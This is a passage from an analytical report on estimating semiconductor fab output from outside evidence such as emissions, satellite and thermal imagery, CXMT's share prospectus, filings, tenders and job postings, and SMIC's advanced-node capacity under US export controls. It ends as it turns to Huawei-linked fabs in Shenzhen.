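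That match was partly luck. Between 2021 and 2022, direct emissions fell by 6% while shipments rose by 7%, so the same method would have put the 2022 figure 13% too low. In 2024, direct emissions of perfluorinated compounds rose by only 3%, although TSMC processed 20% more mask layers. A slight improvement in gas treatment could explain this. TSMC reports destroying 96% of its fluorinated greenhouse gases, and raising that to 97% would cut emissions of them by a quarter.

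Even so, the 13% error from direct emissions is much smaller than the 40% error from electricity. For a fab that reports both, direct emissions are the better indicator of a change in output, as long as the gas treatment stayed the same.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Most fabs that interest analysts don't publish their electricity use. Researchers estimate the electricity use of data centres by counting the cooling equipment in satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They bought high-resolution images and recorded the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. They then estimated how much heat the units could remove and, from that, how much power the computers inside could use.

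The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. They estimated a combined 286 megawatts for four buildings in the other two zones. An estimate based on floor area would have missed the difference between the zones.

Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicate movement because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. They found such signs at three of the four buildings and concluded that the fourth was not yet operating.

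Converting power to computing capacity added a good deal of uncertainty. For the three operating buildings, the 90% interval runs from the equivalent of 36,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 141,000, a factor of almost four. The interval is this wide even with Huawei's estimated chip sales as evidence of which chips filled the buildings, and a fab analyst usually lacks such evidence.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, provides one check on the cooling method. For Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Epoch AI's model gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts fell within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence for the method. If the 300 megawatts refers to the supply that xAI requested from the local utility, it excludes the gas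 turbines on the site, so total demand may have been higher.

The Federation also found that satellite images are generally better for following construction than later activity. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Once a data centre is finished, its exterior changes far less.

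### Why the method is weaker for fabs

A data centre's computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment mainly removes that heat. A fab's cooling equipment also conditions the cleanroom air, so its size depends partly on the building. Some of the fab's heat leaves in exhaust air and wastewater instead. Chillers may also be indoors or shared between fabs.

Converting a fab's power use into wafer output is harder than estimating the power use itself. An AI chip has a known power rating, so dividing a data centre's power by that rating gives at least a rough number of chips. A fab has no equivalent figure, because its electricity use per wafer depends on the node, the age of the fab and how much of its capacity is in use.

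Errors in estimating a fab's power multiply with errors in estimating the electricity used per wafer. The estimated range for Colossus's power ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the published figure. The same spread around a 119-megawatt Phoenix fab would give 79 to 198 megawatts. At 1,920 to 5,100 kWh per wafer, the fab's capacity would be between about 11,000 and 75,000 wafers a month. Knowing the node would narrow this range considerably, but an outsider would still not know how much of the capacity was in use.

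Moving fans and vapour are also less informative at a fab, because the cooling runs regardless of utilisation. Satellite images of TSMC's cooling towers would probably have shown as much activity in 2023 as in 2022.

### Measuring a fab's heat from orbit

Thermal satellites such as SatVu's would let an analyst measure heat without counting cooling units. But nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, so even a perfect heat measurement would have the same weakness as an electricity meter. In 2023, it would have shown heat from TSMC's sites rising about 10% while shipments fell by a fifth.

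Real measurements would be less precise. Cooling towers release much of their heat by evaporating water, so the towers themselves don't get very hot. Wind and humidity can therefore make the same tower look warmer or cooler from one night to the next, even if the fab is doing the same work. An analyst would need many images taken in similar weather before treating a small change as real.

Thermal images are better suited to dating when a new fab switches on. A utility plant still cold months after the announced start of production would be strong evidence against the announcement, but a warm one would be much weaker evidence for it, because a fab can run its air systems and test its tools for a long time before it ships anything.

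A proper test of whether thermal images can measure utilisation would need a fab whose owner publishes utilisation every quarter, and a series of night images from before, during and after a downturn. The method would pass if the cooling towers' temperature above their surroundings fell when utilisation did, and by more than the weather could explain.

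## CXMT in Hefei: tenders, environmental filings, job postings and a share prospectus

CXMT is China's largest maker of DRAM memory chips. It started in 2016 and has three fabs in Beijing and Hefei, an inland city in eastern China. Outsiders long had to estimate its output, but to sell shares in Shanghai, CXMT had to publish a prospectus, which came out in draft on 30 December 2025. China's securities regulator approved the offering in June 2026, according to China Daily's *China greenlights IPO registration of major memory chipmaker CXMT* (2026). CXMT's listing announcement (2026) set 27 July as the first day of trading.

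In its prospectus, CXMT disclosed its utilisation but not its capacity in wafers, so the document is a less direct check than it first appears. CXMT also published its purchases of electricity, water and blank wafers, which make it possible to test several of the indicators outsiders use.

### Utilisation without a wafer count

In its draft prospectus (2025), CXMT puts its utilisation at 85.45% in 2022, 87.06% in 2023, 92.46% in 2024 and 94.63% in the first half of 2025. The section on capacity and output doesn't give the number of wafers behind these percentages, so the prospectus could be consistent with an estimate of either 150,000 or 250,000 wafers a month. When the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked the company to compare its capacity with its competitors', CXMT replied (2025) only that it ranked first in China and fourth in the world, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

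The utilisation figures are still useful, because an outsider could easily have got 2023 wrong. Memory prices had collapsed, and the largest DRAM makers cut production. CXMT's average selling price fell by 44% and it lost 19.2 billion yuan that year, yet it ran its fabs slightly fuller than in 2022. It was still trying to win customers, and idling its tools would not have reduced their depreciation, one of its largest costs. An analyst who knew CXMT's capacity exactly but assumed that its utilisation fell to 65–75%, as TSMC's did in 2023, would have underestimated its wafer output by 14–25%.

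It isn't clear exactly what CXMT counts as utilisation. The exchange noted that the company runs research and production on the same lines, so the percentages may include research wafers.

### Which indicators kept pace with wafers

Blank wafers are the closest thing in the prospectus to a count of wafer starts, since every wafer a fab processes has to be bought first. CXMT discloses what it spent on them each year and an index of the price it paid. The change in quantity follows from the two:

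wafers bought relative to 2022 = spending relative to 2022 ÷ price relative to 2022

CXMT spent 853 million yuan on blank wafers in 2024, 31% more than in 2022. Because the price per wafer had fallen by about a third, it bought 1.97 times as many.

Calculating how much memory CXMT produced takes a few more steps. Dividing the growth in DRAM revenue by the change in average price gives the growth in the amount sold. CXMT discloses the ratio of sales to production, which converts sales into production. As a check, the calculation reproduces the company's own figure of 82.34% annual sales growth between 2022 and 2024.

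| Measure (2022 = 100) | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers bought | 124 | 197 | 174 |
| Water bought | 137 | 216 | 275 |
| Electricity bought | 144 | 234 | 303 |
| Revenue | 110 | 292 | 373 |
| Memory produced | 190 | 334 | 517 |
| Staff at the end of the period | 116 | 167 | 184 |

If an analyst had estimated CXMT's 2024 wafer starts by scaling the 2022 number by the growth in another measure, the estimate would have been too high by 10% using water, 19% using electricity, 48% using revenue and 69% using memory produced, and too low by 15% using staff. These errors are relative to an estimate scaled by blank wafers.

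The amount of memory produced is the worst guide because CXMT was fitting more memory on each wafer. It no longer started wafers on its first generation of DRAM technology and had moved to its third and fourth. The amount of memory per wafer has probably changed again, because CXMT announced mass production of its fifth generation in September 2026 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

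Electricity use grew faster than the number of wafers partly because CXMT was bringing two new production lines into use. Newer generations of memory probably also need more steps per wafer. Higher utilisation should have lowered electricity use per wafer, but evidently not by enough to offset these increases.

The benchmark is also imperfect, because CXMT's purchases of blank wafers fell in the first half of 2025 even though utilisation and electricity use rose. The most likely explanation is that it was using up wafers it had stockpiled in 2024. Averaging over the 18 months to June 2025 removes much of this effect. Over that period, CXMT bought wafers at 1.9 times the 2022 rate and electricity at 2.6 times. An estimate based on electricity would therefore have been about 36% too high, nearly double the error for 2024 alone.

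Revenue became even less useful for estimating wafer output after prices recovered. CXMT's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 150.3 billion yuan, almost ten times that of a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). As late as May, the company had forecast 110–120 billion (China Securities Journal, 2026). Revenue was at least 25% above that forecast even though CXMT knows its own wafer count, so an outsider has little hope of estimating wafer output from sales.

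Market share is also a poor measure of wafer output. CXMT's share of world DRAM sales rose from 3.97% in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.67% in the fourth. Its wafer output probably did not double in those six months, because its fabs were already running at about 95% and most of the equipment for its two newer lines was in place.

### Rough estimates of the number of wafers

The disclosed purchases also allow rough estimates of how many wafers CXMT processed in 2024.

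| Purchases in 2024 | Assumption | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3,275 GWh of electricity | 1,270–1,930 kWh per wafer, as at TSMC from 2021 to 2023 | 141,000–215,000 |
| 24.2 million m³ of water | 8.5 m³ per wafer (TSMC in 2025) to 25 m³ (Micron's plan for New York) | 81,000–237,000 |
| 853 million yuan of blank wafers | 500–900 yuan per wafer in 2022, falling with CXMT's price index | 119,000–214,000 |

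Installed capacity would be about 8% higher than these figures, since utilisation was 92.46%.

The ranges overlap, but that is weaker support than it looks. TSMC makes processors rather than memory, so its electricity and water use per wafer may not apply to CXMT at all. The range of wafer prices is also invented for illustration.

An analyst could replace the invented price with a better one, estimated from a supplier's annual report. In 2023 a company the prospectus calls "Supplier I" sold CXMT 322 million yuan of blank wafers, almost half of what CXMT spent on them that year. If a wafer maker's annual report showed a sale of that size to one customer, that wafer maker would probably be Supplier I. The analyst could then divide its total sales by its shipments to get an average price per wafer, although CXMT might have negotiated a lower one.

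### Land and building records

Land records are among the earliest signs of a new fab. Local governments in China grant industrial land for a fixed term, often by auction, and record the date the term starts. CXMT's rights to its largest plot in Hefei, almost certainly the site of its second fab there, began in August 2021. Its rights to three plots in Beijing began in June and October of that year.

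CXMT started building the second Hefei line in 2021 and the Beijing line in 2022. By the end of June 2025 they were 91% and 79% complete, and the company expected the rest to be ready for use by mid-2026. An analyst watching land records could therefore have known about the sites up to five years before CXMT finished equipping them.

The number of plots is a poor guide to the number of fabs. CXMT's registered buildings in Beijing are at three addresses, but only one address has a chip production building. Another has warehouses, and the third has a hydrogen station, a power plant and a control room. Satellite images would help distinguish a fab from a warehouse, because a warehouse doesn't need rows of cooling towers.

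Land rights are also better evidence of the local government's intentions than of a company's ability to make chips. *China's Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) describes how Chinese cities attract chipmakers by providing land, financing fabs and setting up investment funds. CXMT succeeded with Hefei's support, but HSMC failed even though it had land and the backing of a district government in Wuhan.

Some sites don't appear under the chipmaker's name. A CXMT subsidiary is renting about 160,000 square metres of floor space in Feixi, a county next to the city, from the manager of an industrial park, on a lease that runs until 2044. The prospectus doesn't give the building's purpose, so it may have nothing to do with making wafers, but a search for property owned by CXMT would miss it.

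Building certificates are more precise but arrive late. The one for the first Hefei fab dates from 2022, more than two years after CXMT launched its first memory chip in September 2019. It lists the production building's total floor area as 329,122 square metres. At Jinhua's planned ratio of floor area to wafers, that would be enough for about 72,000 wafers a month. If an eighth of the floor were cleanroom, as at Micron's Boise fab, and each wafer of monthly capacity needed one square metre of cleanroom, as planned in Clay, it would be enough for about 41,000.

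In June 2025 the line at CXMT's second Hefei fab was more than 90% complete, but the company's list of certified buildings included only one chip production building in Hefei. Because of this delay, anyone who added up the certified floor area would have missed one of CXMT's three fabs.

The certificates also record mortgages, which looked like a warning sign at HSMC. At CXMT, 27 of the 30 building entries list a mortgage, yet the company was expanding rapidly. A mortgage on a fab is therefore weak evidence of trouble unless the record contains something more specific, such as HSMC's description of its lithography machine as unused.

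### Environmental filings

A builder in China must get its environmental assessment approved before construction starts. These assessments usually set out planned output, the main equipment, raw materials and expected wastewater, so an analyst can learn a fab's planned capacity from them years before it makes its first wafer. Like the US permits for Micron, they describe a fab at full production. TrendForce notes that even after production begins, a chipmaker has to introduce its process, raise its yield and get customers' approval before nominal capacity turns into shipments.

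CXMT states in its prospectus that all its operating projects have approved environmental assessments. It lists acid and alkaline, fluoride, and ammonia wastewater, which it treats on site before sending it to a municipal plant. An analyst can confirm little more from these categories than that the site is a chip factory. The quantities would be far more informative, because an analyst could compare the wastewater expected at full production with the water a fab actually buys.

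Wastewater treatment buildings are visible from above. CXMT registered one at its first Hefei site in 2022, with a floor area of about 11,000 square metres, and two more in 2023, which brought the total to about 26,000 square metres. The additions suggest that the company expected much more wastewater from the site, even though its main production building had not changed. They don't show whether the cause was more wafers, more steps per wafer or stricter treatment.

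Analysts can also mistake an expensive upgrade for an expansion if they convert the budget in a filing into new wafer capacity. CXMT planned to spend 34.5 billion yuan on the three projects that its share sale would help fund, including 18 billion to move production to a newer generation of technology. But CXMT told the exchange that none of them includes a new production line. The upgrades would change the etching, deposition and cleaning equipment on existing lines, mainly so that each wafer holds more or better memory.

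### Tool tenders

Tenders can give an analyst a better estimate of installed capacity than any building can, often months before the tools arrive. With enough notices, an analyst could look for the scarcest type of tool.

Tools also account for most of a fab's cost. At the end of June 2025, CXMT's machinery had cost 203 billion yuan and its buildings 13.8 billion. The buildings, which are the part visible in satellite imagery, made up about 6% of the total.

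A company may buy many of its tools without a public tender. CXMT says it buys equipment by selecting suppliers, comparing their quotes and assessing the technology, followed by several levels of internal approval. That description doesn't mention public tenders. A lack of tender notices is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese fab has stopped buying tools.

Tool counts based on tenders can also be too high, because some new tools replace old ones. CXMT's spending on outside services rose in 2024 mainly because of the cost of removing machines during line upgrades, according to the exchange's summary of the application. A tender notice for 20 etching tools would look the same whether they were going into an empty cleanroom or replacing 20 older ones. An award also does not prove that the tools were delivered, since a project can fail first, as HSMC did.

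A chipmaker's accounts can partly correct for this. CXMT moves the cost of a new line from "construction in progress" to "fixed assets" only after it has installed and tested the tools or completed trial production. Its fixed assets rose by 81% in 2024, from 84.5 billion to 153.1 billion yuan, so a large amount of equipment became ready for use that year.

The book value of CXMT's equipment can't be used to track capacity for long, because it falls as the tools depreciate. CXMT depreciates its main production tools over eight years and expects some of its current equipment to reach the end of that period between 2028 and 2032. It plans to keep using those tools, so their book value would fall without any loss of capacity.

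### Cleanroom builders and gas suppliers

Companies that build cleanrooms or supply gas often have their own shareholders, so they may disclose a project that the chipmaker keeps quiet about. A contract to fit out a cleanroom usually comes before the tools are moved in, but the contractor may not disclose a problem until much later, as happened with L&K at HSMC.

According to CXMT's documents, the company's accountants and the bank that sponsored its share sale found that CXMT had fairly stable relationships with construction and engineering firms. A contractor known to have worked on the first Hefei fab is therefore a sensible place to look for news of the next one.

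Sales reported by toolmakers and materials suppliers are harder to interpret. CXMT was qualifying new suppliers of equipment and materials, and their share of its purchases had risen significantly. A long-standing supplier could therefore report lower sales to China even as CXMT bought more tools. CXMT also spread its materials spending across many suppliers. The five largest accounted for only 24–31% of it in any period, and the largest accounted for about 8% in the first half of 2025.

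CXMT discloses its spending on gases but excludes bulk gases, which normally include nitrogen. On-site gas plants could fill that gap. A gas company's announcement of a new nitrogen plant beside a fab would be an early sign of the fab's planned scale, but a poor guide to its output, because the supplier sizes the plant for the fab's planned needs and may leave room for a second phase.

### Job postings

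Little has been published on job postings as evidence of fab output. Journalists quote individual advertisements, as they did for Samsung's fab in Taylor, but no study seems to have compared a chipmaker's postings with its wafer output over several years.

CXMT's workforce grew by 44% in 2024, from 9,605 employees to 13,858, and its electricity purchases rose by 63%. Anyone following its recruitment that year would probably have seen that a major expansion was under way earlier than readers of the prospectus did.

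Headcount gives a poor estimate of CXMT's wafer output. At the ratio of staff to wafers that Micron plans for Clay, CXMT's staff at the end of 2024 would have been enough for about 346,000 wafers a month. Leaving out the 4,143 people in research and development lowers the figure to 243,000, which is still above the range based on electricity. Micron's ratio is a plan for 2045, and some of CXMT's employees were preparing lines that had not yet reached full production.

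The location of an advertised job also matters. CXMT rents premises in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Xi'an and Jinan, and in Fukuoka and Yokohama in Japan. Most are office-sized, so a burst of advertisements for engineers in Xi'an would suggest chip design or other research rather than a new fab. Advertisements for shift technicians in Hefei would be better evidence of a new fab.

Companies may also keep recruiting while a project is failing, as HSMC and Jinhua did. The most useful postings name a process step or a type of tool, because a company that requires experience with a particular machine has probably installed one or at least ordered it. Even then, one advertisement repeated for six months may mean either six vacancies or a single vacancy that is hard to fill.

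### What a chipmaker can withhold

Companies decide much of what outsiders can learn from these records. CXMT replaced the names of its main suppliers and most of its largest customers with letters. It said it had taken part in several major research projects but didn't name them. When the exchange asked about capacity, CXMT's public answer gave a ranking. The exchange asked its questions during a preliminary review, and the reply appeared on the same day as the prospectus, so outsiders could not see how the answers changed between drafts.

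Even a complete official registry can omit what an analyst most wants to know. Stokols gives the example of the toolmaker SiCarrier. Its registered owner is an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen, but the US government lists a Huawei department among SiCarrier's aliases.

These omissions from 2025 and 2026 don't by themselves prove that access to Chinese data is shrinking. Proving it would require comparing older and newer filings of the same kind, such as the published environmental assessments for CXMT's first and second Hefei fabs. If the first included a tool list and the second had the same pages blacked out, access would clearly have narrowed. Saving a dated copy of every filing and tender notice when it appears would allow analysts to make such comparisons. Without those copies, a missing notice could mean that the authorities removed it, that the company stopped publishing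 such notices, or that it never held a tender.

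## SMIC in Shanghai and Beijing: capacity at the advanced nodes under export controls

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, publishes its wafer capacity and utilization rate every quarter, whereas CXMT disclosed its utilization but not its capacity. SMIC's figures cover all its fabs in Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities. It doesn't separately report capacity for the lines that make chips at 7 nm or better, which matter most for US export controls and are probably a small part of the total.

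### The totals that SMIC publishes

In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC had capacity for the equivalent of 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month and used 97.3% of it, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) counts each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch wafers, the ratio of their areas. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on 12-inch wafers, and its total capacity is equivalent to about 496,000 of those a month.

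| Period | Monthly capacity (8-inch equivalents) | Monthly capacity (12-inch equivalents) | Utilisation | Wafers sold in the period (8-inch equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 844,250 | 375,000 | 90.4% | 2.12 million |
| Full year 2025 | Over 1 million | Over 444,000 | 93.5% | 9.70 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1,096,500 | 487,000 | 93.7% | 2.87 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1,116,800 | 496,000 | 97.3% | 3.03 million |

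The 2024 figures come from the South China Morning Post's *China's top foundry SMIC posts record revenue despite US sanction warning*, and the 2025 figures come from SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). The newspaper report *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026) also gives the 2026 utilisation and sales figures. All these figures originate with SMIC.

SMIC's total capacity grew by 32% in two years. Some of the growth probably came from newer fabs, such as the delayed one at Jingcheng. An analyst with satellite images could follow construction at these sites and compare it with the growth in capacity, but could not tell how SMIC divides that capacity between nodes.

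Subtracting the older chips from the total wouldn't isolate the advanced ones either, because the totals are too imprecise. SMIC defines utilisation as wafer output divided by estimated quarterly capacity. Three months at the capacity and utilisation reported for the third quarter of 2026 would give about 3.26 million wafers, but SMIC sold 3.03 million. The difference equals roughly 30,000 12-inch wafers a month, the same order of magnitude as estimates of SMIC's entire advanced capacity. Some of it may be research wafers, additions to stock or capacity that came into use late in the quarter. The other two quarters in the table have proportionally similar gaps, so a one-off build-up of stock can't fully explain them.

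SMIC breaks down its wafer revenue by region, application and wafer size. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note from the broker Everbright Securities, reports that 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of that revenue in the third quarter. This percentage is weak evidence about 7 nm production, because 28 nm chips also use 12-inch wafers. The lists of research projects in SMIC's annual and interim results stop at 28 nm, so they do not show that SMIC has gone further.

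SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than expected (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). He meant power-management chips (known as BCD), specialty memory and controllers, which work alongside AI processors. SMIC's research list includes BCD projects at 90 nm and on 8-inch wafers. An analyst who took "AI-related" to mean 7 nm would have mistaken growth in some of SMIC's older processes for growth in its most advanced one.

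### How analysts learned which node SMIC had reached

Outsiders know that SMIC makes 7 nm chips because laboratories have done teardowns, in which technicians remove a chip from a product, cut through it and measure its smallest features under an electron microscope. The research firm TechInsights did this with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. In December 2025 it reported that SMIC had made the chip with an improved version of its earlier process, and that this was China's most advanced domestic chip manufacturing so far, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

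A chip taken from a phone is far better evidence of the process node than anything visible at a fab. But it doesn't show which building it came from, or whether the line that made it processes 2,000 wafers a month or 50,000.

SMIC's advanced-node output is hard to estimate from Huawei's sales. SMIC makes processors for Huawei's phones and Ascend AI accelerators, but TSMC also made many of the Ascend chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these TSMC-made chips in violation of export controls and drew on the stock through 2024 and 2025. Converting Ascend sales from those years into SMIC wafers would therefore wrongly include wafers that TSMC processed in Taiwan.

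### Why a 28 nm fab and a 7 nm fab look alike

A 28 nm line and a 7 nm line use mostly the same types of tools, on wafers of the same size and in the same kind of cleanroom. They differ mainly in how often each wafer goes through the tools. Lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light can't print the finest 7 nm patterns in one exposure, so the fab splits each of those patterns over several exposures, with etching and deposition in between.

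Even a delivery record that names the lithography machine may not show which node a fab is producing. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that ASML's NXT:1980 machines can make 7 nm-class chips, and that ASML is allowed to sell them to China and even to certain SMIC sites. Extreme ultraviolet machines would be a clearer sign of advanced-node production, but export controls keep them out of China.

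The extra exposures reduce the number of wafers a line can handle. If lithography is the bottleneck:

wafer starts per month = exposures the machines can make per month ÷ exposures per wafer

As a hypothetical example, suppose a fab's machines can make 1.2 million exposures a month, and a wafer needs 40 exposures at 28 nm and 80 at 7 nm. The fab could start 30,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, 15,000 at 7 nm, or a mix of 20,000 at 28 nm and 5,000 at 7 nm. The roof would be identical in all three cases. The substation and cooling towers might not differ much either, because a 7 nm wafer takes more energy but the fab would process fewer wafers.

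Growth in SMIC's reported total can therefore be a misleading measure of growth in its advanced capacity. If SMIC adjusts its figures only for wafer size, converting the whole fab in this example from 28 nm to 7 nm would halve its reported capacity, so advanced capacity could increase greatly in a quarter when the total grew little. Strong growth in the total could also come entirely from older nodes.

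### A bridge between two fabs

One feature of SMIC's advanced production seems to be visible from outside. In the October SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) described an enclosed "wafer bridge" between two SMIC fabs, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers from one to the other. One fab was on the Entity List and made advanced processors. The other officially ran only older processes, so it could import many tools that its neighbour couldn't. Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings effectively share one continuous cleanroom and work as a single fab.

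They illustrate the claim with an image, but the passage about the bridge doesn't name the fabs or date the image, so it is hard for others to find the site in an archive and work out when the bridge was built.

The argument that SMIC is evading controls needs several further steps, and an image from above supports only the first.

| Claim | Can an image show it? | Evidence that would settle it |
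|---|---|---|
| A structure joins the two fabs | Yes | The image itself |
| The structure carries wafers | No, it could hold pipes or a walkway | Building plans, or a contract for the track |
| Tools in the unlisted fab process advanced wafers | No | Wafer-tracking records, or accounts from staff |
| The listed fab could not have bought those tools | No | A tool list for the unlisted fab, and export licences |

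Patel and colleagues state as fact that the bridge has a wafer track, and they may have had other evidence for it. Their only argument that tools are shared is a rhetorical question about whether readers believe that nothing crosses the bridge.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a wafer track is only useful for moving wafers and SMIC has a strong motive to give its advanced line access to imported tools. But chipmakers also connect fabs for ordinary reasons, as Micron plans to do in New York. Wafers for older chips might cross the bridge to use spare capacity in the other fab, or a measuring tool that only one fab has. A list of the unlisted fab's tools would be the best way to decide between these explanations. If that fab had far more etching tools than its older processes needed, the excess would be hard to explain except by sharing.

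The passage quotes neither SMIC nor any toolmaker about the bridge. Elsewhere in the report, executives of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA discuss how export controls affected their sales, but their comments don't help establish whether the two fabs share tools. SMIC describes US restrictions as a risk to its supply chain and says it was added to the Entity List in 2020.

SMIC also reports that in 2024 the United States put some of its affiliates under "Footnote 5" of the list, which carries stricter rules. The unlisted fab may have been one of them. If so, it no longer has the freedom to import tools that it had in October 2024, although the bridge may still be there.

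SMIC's fabs belong to several companies, so two connected buildings can have different legal status. SMIC names nine of these companies in its interim results, three with "Beijing" in their names. Under the current rules, each company has to be named on the Entity List to be covered by it. An analyst who finds a bridge between two buildings therefore also needs company and land records to learn who owns each one.

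### Changing the mix without building anything

SMIC could add tools to its advanced lines without a bridge. Patel and colleagues point out that a supplier can deliver tools to a warehouse, and the buyer can later move them into any fab. From above, this would look like any other truck leaving a warehouse. The absence of a bridge is therefore poor evidence that a listed fab has no access to its neighbours' tools.

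Stockpiling also makes purchases harder to interpret. In 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies can rush to order several years' worth of equipment when the United States tightens its rules, because Japan and the Netherlands often follow months later or not at all. They say SMIC has stockpiled a considerable amount. A surge in imports may therefore precede any increase in capacity by years. SMIC spent $8.4 billion on property, plant and equipment in 2025, but an analyst can't estimate wafer capacity from that figure without knowing how much of the equipment was in storage.

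Some changes in the product mix don't require moving tools. According to 付 and 王, SMIC moved capacity from phone chips and some consumer chips, where it was no longer needed, to specialty memory and power chips. Revenue from industrial and automotive chips rose by about 26% in the third quarter of 2026, while total capacity grew by only 1.8%. Higher prices may account for some of the revenue growth, but the difference is large enough to suggest that SMIC can change what it makes much faster than it can add capacity.

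Converting a 28 nm line to 7 nm is slower. The fab needs more etching, deposition and measuring tools for the additional steps, and engineers may take months to get enough working chips from each wafer. But all of this happens indoors, so the best outside evidence would come from tool suppliers, specialised job advertisements and, eventually, more teardowns.

### Estimates for 2025 to 2027

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues published what they called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below. The table compares it with SMIC's reported totals.

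| Date | Estimated advanced capacity (12-inch wafer starts per month) | Share of SMIC's total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45,000 | About 10% at most |
| 2026 | 60,000 | About 12% of the third-quarter total |
| 2027 | 80,000 | – |

The passage gives no method or range for the figures and doesn't mention satellite images or other evidence from SMIC's sites. The same report argues for tighter export controls, and a high capacity figure makes that case look more urgent. This makes it more important to know the method, but it isn't a reason to assume the figure is too high.

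The same report puts CXMT's capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers a month, which allows a rough check of SemiAnalysis's work. CXMT's electricity purchases in the first half of 2025, converted at TSMC's electricity use per wafer, suggest an installed capacity of between 193,000 and 294,000 wafers a month. The SemiAnalysis figure falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support.

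Other reports on SMIC's advanced output are less specific. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had run "tens of thousands of wafers" of its main AI chip at SMIC, a total for an unstated period rather than a monthly capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited 7nm capacity as a more pressing problem for China than chip design.

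That shortage doesn't contradict the SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips. Fifteen companies competing for wafers could all be short of them whether the supply was 30,000 a month or 60,000.

None of these reports gives a monthly figure to compare with SemiAnalysis's, so they don't show how much experts disagree. The rise from 45,000 to 80,000 is forecast growth, not a margin of error. A forecast based on different evidence, such as tool deliveries to particular fabs, would be more useful than another based on the same industry contacts.

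SMIC's total capacity figures can't show whether the forecast growth occurred, because the increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary expansion. The forecast increase for the whole year, from 45,000 to 60,000 12-inch wafers, would add about 34,000 8-inch equivalents to the total. SMIC added 20,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and at that rate it would add 34,000 in less than two quarters.

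Sales by application provide a crude upper limit on the number of advanced wafers. In the third quarter of 2026, phones accounted for 14.3% of SMIC's wafer revenue, and computers and tablets for 18.3%, according to 凤凰网. Suppose that all of SMIC's advanced chips fell into these two categories, and that the categories contained nothing else. Then:

advanced wafers = 32.6% of all wafers sold ÷ price relative to SMIC's average

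The average price was about $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. If advanced wafers cost twice as much, SMIC could have sold at most 73,000 of them a month. At three times the average, the limit would be 49,000, and at four times, 37,000. These multiples are assumptions. SMIC could have sold all of the estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month only if each cost less than about $5,500.

But the limit depends heavily on where SMIC counts AI processors. If some of them are in consumer electronics, which brought in another 40.6% of wafer revenue, the limit at three times the average price rises from 49,000 to about 110,000 a month. Sales in the first half of 2026 give some reason to consider this possibility. Revenue from phone, computer and tablet chips was about 2% lower than a year earlier, while revenue from consumer electronics rose by 36%. Either SMIC's advanced output grew much less than SemiAnalysis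 expected, the new output replaced older chips in the same categories, or SMIC counted part of it elsewhere.

Subsidiaries' accounts could narrow the estimate more than further images of the same roofs would. Several of SMIC's fabs have outside shareholders, and in 2025 SMIC was working to buy out the minority owners of one Beijing subsidiary, SMNC, and to increase the capital of another subsidiary, SMSC. Such deals often require a company to publish separate revenue and equipment figures for the subsidiary. If a teardown or a supplier's records tied the advanced process to one of these subsidiaries, an analyst could estimate its wafer output from its own sales rather than the whole group's.

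## Huawei-linked fabs in Shenzhen: working out who runs a building

Outsiders know SMIC runs its own fabs, even when they can't tell which node each one uses, but they disagree about who runs some of the buildings in Shenzhen. Journalists, analysts and US officials have linked a group of state-owned chip companies there to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. Huawei denies operating such a network.

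The operator matters because analysts use it to guess what a building makes. A plant could add thousands of advanced wafers a month to China's output if Huawei is equipping it to make its phone and AI processors, but probably none if it belongs to SwaySure, a memory company. Export rules also depend on the owner.

### How the network became public

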